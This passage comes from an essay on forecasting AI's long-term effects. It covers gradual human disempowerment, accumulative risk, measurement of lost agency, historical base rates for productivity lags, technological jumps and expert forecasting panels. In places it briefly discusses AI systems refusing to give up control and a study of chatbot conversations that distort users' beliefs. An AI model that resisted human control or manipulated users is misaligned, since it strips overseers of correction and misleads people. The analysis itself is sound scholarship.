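The fourth premise leaves out the possibility that a loss in one area provokes a correction in another. For example, workers who lose their jobs can vote for parties that promise redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026) finds this less reliable than economic theories predict, because workers hurt by technology have often voted for right-wing populists instead. It tries to explain this by what people get from work besides pay, such as status and purpose. Voters may well react strongly to AI in ways that do little to restore their economic influence.

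The fifth premise is the hardest to establish. Institutions have recovered from serious failures before, and Parliament eventually regulated the mills. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux gives three reasons why lost control might not return: AI systems in charge would have to agree to give it up, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from many organisations at once would be very expensive. The last two make recovery difficult, not impossible. Only the first could make the loss of control permanent, and it depends on AI systems refusing to give up control, which brings the argument closer to the older fear of an AI takeover.

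### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a gradual path to catastrophe, but hers ends in collapse. In the view she calls *decisive*, a single superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In her *accumulative* view, many AI systems cause smaller harms that weaken society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

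Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

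A simple calculation shows why accumulated weakness matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of an attack on this scale. If a healthy society would fail to recover from 1% of such attacks, the chance of collapse within 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 1%

If a weakened society would fail to recover from 20% of attacks, the chance of an unrecoverable attack rises to about 18%, even though attacks are no more common. A forecaster who studied only how likely attacks are would miss this increase.

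Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without such a shock, while the economy keeps growing and the power stays on. Failing power grids and bank runs would therefore support Kasirzadeh's account, whereas theirs is compatible with institutions that work better than ever but serve someone other than the people who have lost control.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is evidence of resilience as well as fragility. She accepts that nobody yet knows which signals would warn of a collapse. She recommends that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, with central oversight for the most advanced AI.

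### Resistance and the "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both accounts for leaving out most of what people do when technology threatens them. He credits them with including politics and culture, but objects that they describe only feedback in which each harm makes the next one worse, and none that limits the harm.

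He identifies several processes that could change the course of events:

- *Interpretation.* People act on what they believe is happening. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. Similarly, if the public blames AI for job losses, it may not matter politically whether AI caused them.
- *Conflict.* People who depend on the AI industry for a living could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence. Jedlička cites the Luddites and the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He thinks today's threatened workers may organise better because many are highly skilled.
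- *Different institutions.* The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, and early choices can be hard to reverse. He therefore expects several paths instead of one worldwide loss of control.
- *Attachment and resentment.* Some people will form close bonds with AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it.

Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society before the technology exists. He calls this a *social singularity*, which comes from people expecting a *technological singularity*, the point at which AI improves so fast that society changes beyond recognition. The break has to be powerful enough to redirect how companies develop AI or how governments control it, so a protest or a delayed law would not count. People who believed a prediction of superintelligence could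 then make it false by stopping the development. They might also fail, or a government might suppress the movement and strengthen its own hold on power.

The criticism of one-way feedback is sound. Let *H* be people's influence on a scale from 0 to 1. Each year AI removes a share *a* of it. Resistance restores some, depending on how much people have lost, 1 − *H*, and how much they still have to fight with, *H*:

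d*H*/d*t* = *bH*(1 − *H*) − *aH*

Without resistance, *b* is zero and *H* falls towards zero. If *b* is larger than *a*, influence settles at 1 − *a*/*b*. For example, if *a* is 5% a year and *b* is 10%, people keep half of their influence. But if AI policing and surveillance reduce *b* to 4%, *H* falls towards zero. Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, so the equation only illustrates the disagreement, which is about *b*. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues of ignoring *b*, while they expect AI to make it smaller, since a state with AI security forces could contain a revolt.

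Jedlička's historical examples don't fully answer the argument that gradual change could end human control. The Luddites lost, and later factory reformers did better, but at a time when mill owners still needed workers. Hollywood writers, whom he also mentions, won limits on AI in 2023 after striking for almost five months, but the studios still needed scripts. Strikes work because employers depend on the strikers, and AI might change that. Votes, lawsuits and consumer boycotts depend less on labour, so they are better evidence for his side. The lawsuits against Character.AI, for example, did not require anyone to withhold work.

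Jedlička admits that he has no systematic method for turning these processes into scenarios, and that they could take years or decades. He also allows that events might follow the gradual accounts for a long time until unrest suddenly interrupts them. His critique makes a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness seem less likely, but it raises the possibility of violent futures as well as hopeful ones. The social singularity is also hard to forecast, because revolutions often surprise even the people who take part in them.

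### Attempts to measure it

The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, potential distortion of beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 with this problem.

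Moderate or severe problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, such problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and users rated the conversations with problems more favorably than average. The rise might reflect a change in who left ratings. The study also does not measure control over institutions, and a country could leave its budget to AI even if very few of its chatbot users were deluded.

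*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a measure for institutions based on *decisive coalitions*, groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a committee of five people that decides by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three, all of them human. If AI systems replace two members, only one of the ten is still all human, though every decisive coalition still needs at least one person. If AI systems replace a third member, they can decide without any human agreement.

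AI can also reduce human control by shrinking the number of people who decide, or by choosing which options they see. Control over the options is harder to notice, because five people may still vote freely on three proposals after an AI system has discarded fifty. In Moon and Boudreaux's model, the process ends when a single smallest coalition decides everything. They have not yet shown how close any real institution is to that point, but RAND was developing "agency audits" to assess this in June 2026.

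*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models the loss of skills. People who study a problem for their own benefit also add to what their community knows. AI agents that give very accurate personal advice remove much of the reason to study, so shared knowledge can shrink past a tipping point. According to the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can make people better off in the model, but very accurate agents can make them worse off. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason why recovery could become harder as AI becomes more useful.

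### Signs to watch

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much popular culture it produces. Boudreaux would add how often people override AI, how long they have to decide and how many tasks one system controls. But a low override rate could mean either that people have stopped checking or that AI has stopped making mistakes. Planting errors would show whether people are still checking, much as airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners.

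| What to watch | Would make gradual disempowerment more likely | Would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Public revenue | Governments depend on a few AI companies as wage taxes shrink | Many citizens own shares in AI, or voters control how governments spend the tax on its profits |
| Human review | Reviewers miss planted errors and have less time for each decision | Reviewers catch the errors and can refuse a recommendation without penalty |
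| Legislation | Popular limits on AI repeatedly fail or go unenforced | Governments pass limits that large AI companies oppose, and enforce them |
| Resistance | Employers and states use AI to defeat strikes and protests | Campaigns win binding rules, including for people whose work AI can do |
| Recovery | Organisations can no longer function when their AI systems are off | Organisations regularly practise working without them and keep trained staff |

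People can delegate a great deal to AI and still be able to take it back, so heavy use of AI does not by itself belong in the middle column. Changes in several rows at once would be more worrying than a large change in one, because the argument depends on losses that reinforce one another. Comparing countries would also help. If one country kept people in charge of important decisions for a decade or more without falling behind its rivals, that would be strong evidence against the premise that competition forces everyone to replace people with AI.

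## What can be inferred from historical cases

Many of the forecasts described so far rest on history. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on electricity, Kulveit and colleagues on oil states, and Jedlička on the Luddites. There are three ways to draw an inference from the past, and each needs different evidence:

- *Analogy* compares AI with one earlier case. It can show that something is possible and suggest what to look for, but one case can't show how likely it is to happen again.
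- A *base rate* is how often, or how quickly, something happened in a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a forecast takes its starting estimate. It gives a number, but a different choice of cases can give a very different number.
- *Mechanism transfer* identifies what caused a past result and checks whether the same cause is at work now. It can explain why AI should differ from earlier technologies. It fails if historians have the cause wrong, as they may with electrification, where Goldfarb blames immature motors and David blames slow reorganisation.

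### Three analogies for AI

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares the risks of AI with those of nuclear technology, because both have civilian and military uses and could do irreversible harm. He compares its economic effects with those of the Industrial Revolution, when factories wiped out much of the trade in mid-priced goods and left cheap mass production and expensive craftsmanship. He expects AI to do the same to legal, analytical and creative work. He also treats AI as the latest wave of computing, after the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone. In each wave, millions of people gained a new tool while a few companies controlled its production.

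The nuclear analogy supports inspections and export controls, the industrial one supports retraining and competition law, and the computing one supports protecting privacy. The analogies also fail in different ways. The nuclear one fails because a bomb needs rare materials and large plants, while anyone can copy an AI model once its weights (the numbers that training produces) are public. Makrehchi therefore doubts that treaties like those for nuclear weapons would work fast enough.

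Using several analogies keeps a forecaster from taking every detail from one case, but it doesn't show how much weight each analogy deserves. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be manageable, with a small chance of extreme ones. In support, he lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed them all. Spain absorbed one of these, the Columbian Exchange (the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492), but the Aztec and Inca empires did not survive it.

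His five tests for whether AI has left the historical pattern are more useful. They ask whether:

- simple scaling trends still predict performance;
- AI systems improve themselves without human oversight;
- audits keep harm in check;
- computing power, energy and data still limit progress;
- labour markets, schools and courts can adapt within years.

The evidence on the first test is now mixed, because OpenAI's models have recently improved at predicting text much faster than the earlier trend. However, the tests have no numerical pass marks, so two people could disagree about the result given the same evidence.

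### A base rate for the productivity lag

A forecaster might ask how long a general-purpose technology takes to produce a measurable gain in productivity. The usual reference class has three members:

- *Steam: about 80 years.* James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimates that steam added only 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points between 1850 and 1870.
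- *Electricity: about 40 years*, from the first commercial power stations to the factory boom of the 1920s.
- *Computers: 24 years*, from the first microprocessor in 1971 to 1995, when American productivity growth began to pick up.

The average lag is

(80 + 40 + 24)/3 = 48 years

Turning this into a date requires a starting year for AI. Three candidates are 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest, and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

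| Cases used | Average lag | AI starts in 1956 | AI starts in 2012 | AI starts in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 48 years | 2004 | 2060 | 2070 |
| Without steam | 32 years | 1988 | 2044 | 2054 |
| Without electricity | 52 years | 2008 | 2064 | 2074 |
| Without computers | 60 years | 2016 | 2072 | 2082 |

The same method therefore gives dates from 1988 to 2082. All the dates in the 1956 column have passed without a clear gain in national productivity from AI. Anyone who counts from 1956 has to conclude that AI is taking longer than electricity or computers did, though it has not yet taken as long as steam.

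The average also ignores the order of the cases. Each lag is shorter than the one before, by a factor of about 0.55. If that trend continued, AI's lag would be about 13 years, which would put the gain in 2025 or 2035 for the two later starting dates. But three cases are weak evidence of a trend. If there is no trend, and AI's lag is equally likely to rank anywhere among those of the four technologies, it has a one in four chance of being shorter than 24 years and a one in four chance of being longer than 80. Counting from 2022, there is then a 50% chance that the gain comes either before 2046 or after 2102.

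Fink, Menéndez and Raffo studied a larger set of cases in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, covering 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average adoption lag of 41 years. The lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000, which supports the idea that AI will arrive quickly in most countries. However, they measured when a country began to use a technology, not when it became more productive. They also found that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

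### How a base rate can mislead

Steam, electricity and computers are in the reference class because they succeeded. Economists usually identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight, so a promising one that disappointed never joins the list. Suppose that a share *q* of equally promising technologies never produce a measurable gain. The chance that AI produces one within *T* years is then

(1 − *q*) × *F*(*T*)

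where *F*(*T*) is the share of successful technologies that took *T* years or less. All three cases took 80 years or less, so a forecaster who looks only at them would be almost certain of a gain within 80 years. If *q* were 40%, the chance would be only 60%. Nobody has a good estimate of *q*, because nobody kept a list of the technologies that people once expected to be the next steam engine.

The cases are also related to one another. Edison's first power station ran on steam engines, and computers run on electricity. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as informative as that of

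*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the three lags are worth 1.5 independent cases, and even 31 technologies would be worth only about 1.9. The true correlation is unknown, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the same countries tend to lead or trail in one technology after another. A dataset with thousands of pairs of countries and technologies therefore contains much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

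Another problem is that people choose the start dates after they know the outcome. The electricity era could start with Edison's light bulb in 1879, his power station in 1882 or the Niagara Falls plant in 1894. The information technology era could start in 1952, when a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the American presidential election, or with the microprocessor. Jovanovic and Rousseau instead start each era when the technology reaches 1% diffusion in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. With these dates, the lag for electricity shrinks to about 26 years, almost the same as for computers. A forecaster who adopts this rule has to date the start of the AI era in the same way.

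The 1956 column in the table above breaks that principle, because it applies lags measured from a mature version of each technology to an immature version of AI. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, and mines used such engines for half a century before Watt improved them. Dating AI from 1956 is like dating steam power from Newcomen's engine, whereas 2012 and 2022 are more like the date of Watt's patent.

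The end of the lag is just as hard to date. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) calculates that computers, software and communications equipment were already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth between 1974 and the mid-1990s, more than steam ever added in Britain. By this measure computers were hardly late, and Crafts thinks the puzzle is why economists expected more from them sooner. The date for electricity depends heavily on one estimate of how much factories gained from putting a separate motor on each machine. Without that gain, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year even in the 1920s.

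### How often technologies jump

Reference classes can also show how often technical progress is abrupt. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes a study of 38 trends by AI Impacts, a research group that she founded. The trends include the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. AI Impacts (2019) defines the size of a jump, in years, as

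(progress since the last record ÷ average yearly progress before it) − years since the last record

For example, the highest temperature at which a known material could conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by about 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it by about 60 kelvins, which the study counts as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A jump is *large* if it equals at least 100 years of such progress. It is *robust* if the researchers judged that the earlier trend was clear and that the new record plainly departed from it.

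Ten events caused large, robust jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one such jump. These jumps made up about 14% of progress in an average trend, so most progress was much smoother.

The 32% is only a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers looked for jumps by asking the public for examples, offering a bounty and searching online for abrupt-looking graphs. Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to correct for this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. He judged that 12 of them (24%) had seen a big jump, and guessed that about a third of those, or 8% of the total, would meet the stricter standard. His sample is fairer, but he relied mostly on encyclopedia entries and his own judgement, and Wikipedia's editors had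 presumably left out most technologies that failed.

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of even ten years. Chess programs improved very smoothly. AlexNet, which many people treat as the start of modern AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest, though that trend was short. Two narrow tests are too few to estimate how often such jumps happen in AI, and the study predates today's language models.

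A jump in a technical measure also may not change society. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never had enough passengers or cargo and ended up laying telegraph cables. The printing press did change society, but it caused no robust jump in book production figures. Instead, growth sped up, with the number of books doubling every 43 years rather than every 104. A commenter on Sempere's post asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. The improvements that a shipbuilder in Seville could have watched over decades reached people in Mexico all at once.

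The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can cause a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but liners still held the speed record for crossing the ocean because no aeroplane could fly that far. Once aeroplanes' range reached about 1,600 miles, the record rose to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who had followed both speed and range could have predicted this jump. Similarly, once AI agents become reliable enough to finish a job alone, employers could get years of improvement in speed and cost at once.

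### Do the old causes of delay apply to AI?

Mechanism transfer starts by identifying what delayed the effects of earlier technologies. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, Nicholas Crafts lists the main causes as slow improvement in the technology and the need for complementary investment, reorganisation and learning. He finds it quite plausible that AI will follow the same course. But none of the earlier technologies could do cognitive work on their own, so a forecaster has to check separately whether each cause applies to AI.

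| Cause of delay | Past example | Why it may not limit AI | Why it may limit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature technology | A year of steam power cost a Lancashire mill as much per horsepower in 1830 as in 1800 | Models improve within months | Rare errors can rule out a cheap and capable system |
| Capital replacement | Mill owners kept engines they had already paid for | AI runs on computers and phones that people already own | Data centres, power lines and robots take years to build |
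| Retraining | Workers had to learn new routines | People can instruct AI in ordinary language, and developers can copy a new skill to every system | People still have to learn when to distrust the results |
| Redesign of work | Electric factories needed new layouts | AI can plan new procedures, and new firms can start with them | Staff have to agree on who loses authority, and much of what they know is unwritten |
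| Regulation | Local control held back regional power networks | AI can prepare applications, and firms can move to permissive countries | Trials, courts and parliaments keep their own timetables |

The best argument that AI will avoid the delays that slowed earlier technologies is that it adds to the supply of engineers, managers and teachers as it spreads, so early adoption could speed up later adoption. AI could also spread without old firms changing first. A new company staffed mostly by AI has no habits to unlearn, and its owner could copy a department that works well as often as demand allows. Older competitors would then have to adapt quickly or close.

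AI might also produce the inventions it needs. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", and Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks AI is probably another such method. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies have usually changed societies very gradually, but argues that AI could be a revolutionary technology, not just a general-purpose one, if it eventually replaces human labour.

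The best argument that the old delays will return needs only one of the five causes to hold, because a project can't finish before its slowest necessary step. Suppose a hospital needs two years to connect new software to its records, two to retrain its staff, three to redesign their work and four to get approval. If it does these one after another, they take 11 years. AI that shortens the first three by 90% cuts the total to

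0.7 + 4 = 4.7 years

But if the hospital does all four at the same time, it needs four years with or without AI. Some of the steps are also slow on purpose. Patients may want a long trial before they trust a machine, and making the machine more capable doesn't change that.

Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical. Someone still has to poach eggs, cut hair and comfort crying toddlers, and software can't do any of this without a body. Steam power was also slow to reach much of the economy. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, almost half of British steam power was still in mining and cotton, while farming and most services hardly used it.

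Both arguments are partly right, but for different industries. Software companies may avoid most of the delays that slowed earlier technologies, while hospitals probably won't. Forecasters who apply the mechanisms behind those delays to AI should therefore expect lags to vary widely by industry.

The effect on the whole economy depends on how large the fast-improving industries are. If industries that make up 5% of output raised their productivity by 20% a year, national productivity would grow by about one extra percentage point a year. That would be a very large gain by historical standards, even if nothing changed in hospitals, restaurants or building sites. If only 1% of the economy improved that fast, the gain would be 0.2 points a year, about as much as steam contributed during the first two decades of railways.

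### Arguments about AI as arguments about history

Forecasters can agree about what today's models do and still make very different choices about cases, dates and causes. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that most disagreement about AI's long-term effects comes from such choices. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. In their account, the two camps disagree about three questions that technical knowledge does not settle:

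- Is intelligence possible without biology, and could people recognise it?
- How much of the past and future should a forecast cover?
- Does technical progress tend to accelerate, continue steadily or stall?

The last question depends on whether innovations remove bottlenecks faster than new ones appear. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks they do. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that each new curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole is exponential. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has long worked on fitting S-curves, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. It is hard to tell from past data who is right. A logistic curve that has reached a share *F* of its ceiling grows at 1 − *F* times the exponential rate, so at 5% of the ceiling its growth rate is only 5% below the exponential one.

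People have made wrong forecasts with both accelerating curves and S-curves. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal production as a starting point and predicted that the pace of progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and found a ceiling of about 72%, though he warned that his forecast was only notional. About 92% of Americans now use the internet.

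Fisher and Severini are right that fitting a curve to the past requires a prior belief about how history works, but they are less convincing when they suggest that the three questions may never have full answers. The question about biology matters little for many social effects. For example, the designers of HAWK withdrew their signature scheme because an AI model had found an attack on it, and it made no difference whether the model was truly intelligent. The question about progress is becoming easier to study because researchers can now measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Their estimates are still disputed, but the dispute is partly about data.

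Fisher and Severini also warn that a view of history can affect what happens next. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it before their rivals do, which makes AGI more likely. This is the opposite of Jedlička's social singularity, in which people who believe the same prediction stop the technology before it arrives.

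## Expert forecasts and their record

Forecasters can draw several starting estimates from history, but they have no agreed way to choose among them. Another approach is to ask many well-informed people for numerical forecasts, combine their answers and later check them against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for AI since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

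### How a forecasting panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and AI industry workers. About 60 *superforecasters* and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate forecasting records, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

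Each survey covers one theme. A good question specifies a quantity, a date and a source that will settle the answer, and panel members see these details before they reply. For example, the panel forecast the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, because nobody could check an answer to "How much will AI change work?" Each member gave a middle estimate, which they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They also gave a lower estimate, with a 25% chance that the result would fall below it, and an upper estimate, with a 25% chance that the result would exceed it. The median expert's middle estimate was 18%, and the median lower estimate was 9%.

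Even carefully written questions can be misunderstood or rely on figures that are later revised. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in schools because many people had misunderstood it. Their question on working hours listed the current share as 2%, but a later version of the study that figure came from gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%.

The institute usually reports the median answer, because a few extreme answers barely affect it. For probabilities that have to add up to 100%, it reports the mean, since medians need not add up. Murphy and colleagues also divided the total spread of the forecasts into two parts:

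total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' average forecasts

The two parts were almost equal, at 49% and 51%, so a policymaker who consulted only one expert would miss about half of the uncertainty.

Combining answers does not correct for bias in who agrees to take part. Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the institute's main lists had completed a survey by late 2025. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers so that the experts resembled the original lists in observable ways, and the main results did not change. But reweighting cannot fully correct for unobserved differences. For example, people who expect a great deal from AI may be more eager to answer monthly questions about it.

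Once the outcome is known, the institute can score the forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, a common measure is the *Brier score*,

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If it happens, the first scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.04 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 either way.

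The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Scoring rules with this property are called *proper*, and LEAP uses them to set part of its members' pay. It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones, because events with a 20% chance do happen one time in five.

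### What the panel expects

In April and May 2026 the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts on average assigned a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9, 11% to level 10 (the start of a new epoch) and 30% to lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

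In the summer of 2025, experts gave a 63% chance of level 8 or higher, compared with 70% now. Some of that change could come from different people answering, so the institute also compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the participants, 15% raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The share of these experts who thought level 8, the level compared with electricity, was the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

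Later surveys asked about harms and benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 and covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The next survey, in June and July, asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. But the panel expected life satisfaction to change very little. The world average was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, and most groups expected about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040, whether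 progress was slow or rapid.

### A vote share is not a probability

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. But the experts had actually estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expected share of the vote can differ from the probability of winning. For example, a candidate who expects to get 55% of the vote may have a much better than 55% chance of winning the election.

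The difference can be large. Suppose that if progress really is rapid, 80% of the panel will say so, and if it isn't, 10% will say so anyway. An expert who gives rapid progress a probability *q* should expect it to receive a share of

0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

A share of 23% then implies that *q* is about 19%. If the two percentages were 60% and 20%, the same share would imply that *q* was 7.5%.

Readers pointed out in November 2025 that the institute had mistakenly presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress. By early December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

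Readers also objected that the slow scenario was not very slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose. One of the researchers replied that the question was only about which scenario matched best, and agreed to make this clearer in the results.

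The panel's 2026 question about AGI is easier to interpret because it concerns the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median answer among experts was 80%. Their median date for that agreement, if it happens, is 2050.

### Economists on growth

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) presents a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, conducted from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Economists gave a 14% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 47% chance of moderate progress. Rapid progress meant AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. The economists' combined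 61% was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%, so the two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become.

The survey also asked for *conditional forecasts*, which are forecasts of one thing on the assumption that another happens. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year overall, and by 3.5% a year if AI progress was rapid. The extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than under the overall forecast. In the rapid case, economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall.

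This design separates how likely rapid progress is from how much it would matter. If *P* is the probability of rapid progress, expected growth is

*g* = *P* × *g*(rapid) + (1 − *P*) × *g*(not rapid)

If we treat the medians as averages, the economists' forecasts imply growth of about 2.3% without rapid progress, because 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 is roughly 2.5. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by only one percentage point. Someone who also gave rapid progress a 14% chance but expected it to bring growth of 20% a year would forecast 4.8% overall. These economists therefore disagree with people who expect explosive growth mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

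Critics often say that economists *anchor* on past growth, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. The economists' written explanations provide some evidence for this. Some doubted that a rich economy could keep growing by 10% or more a year because none ever has, and others cited the long delays after electrification. The last decade in which US growth averaged more than 3.5% a year was 1992 to 2001. It would be surprising if an economy in which robots could do nearly all factory work grew no faster than the US did then, when offices were first connecting to the internet.

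One reader of the study objected that economists think of AI as a way to speed up existing work, although robots could remove the need for buildings, shifts and layers of management designed around people. David thought early factory owners made a similar mistake with electric motors.

The economists did allow for faster growth, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2050 in the rapid case. That scenario also mainly describes what AI can do, and businesses would still have to adopt it. LEAP experts, most of whom are not economists, forecast somewhat faster growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of June and July, they expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%.

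Conditional forecasts are also hard to check because only one of the possible scenarios will occur. If AI progress is not rapid, there will be no outcome to compare with the 3.5% forecast.

### Forecasts with known outcomes

The panel's most striking miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts surveyed in August and September 2025 gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

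AI helped to solve two of them within 15 months. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, according to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

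The 20% forecast therefore has a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Many of the experts who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in the next five years is

1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%

The panel's forecast was close to this, which suggests that the panel expected AI to hardly change the rate. Experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. They were right to expect a solution soon, though OpenAI published one first.

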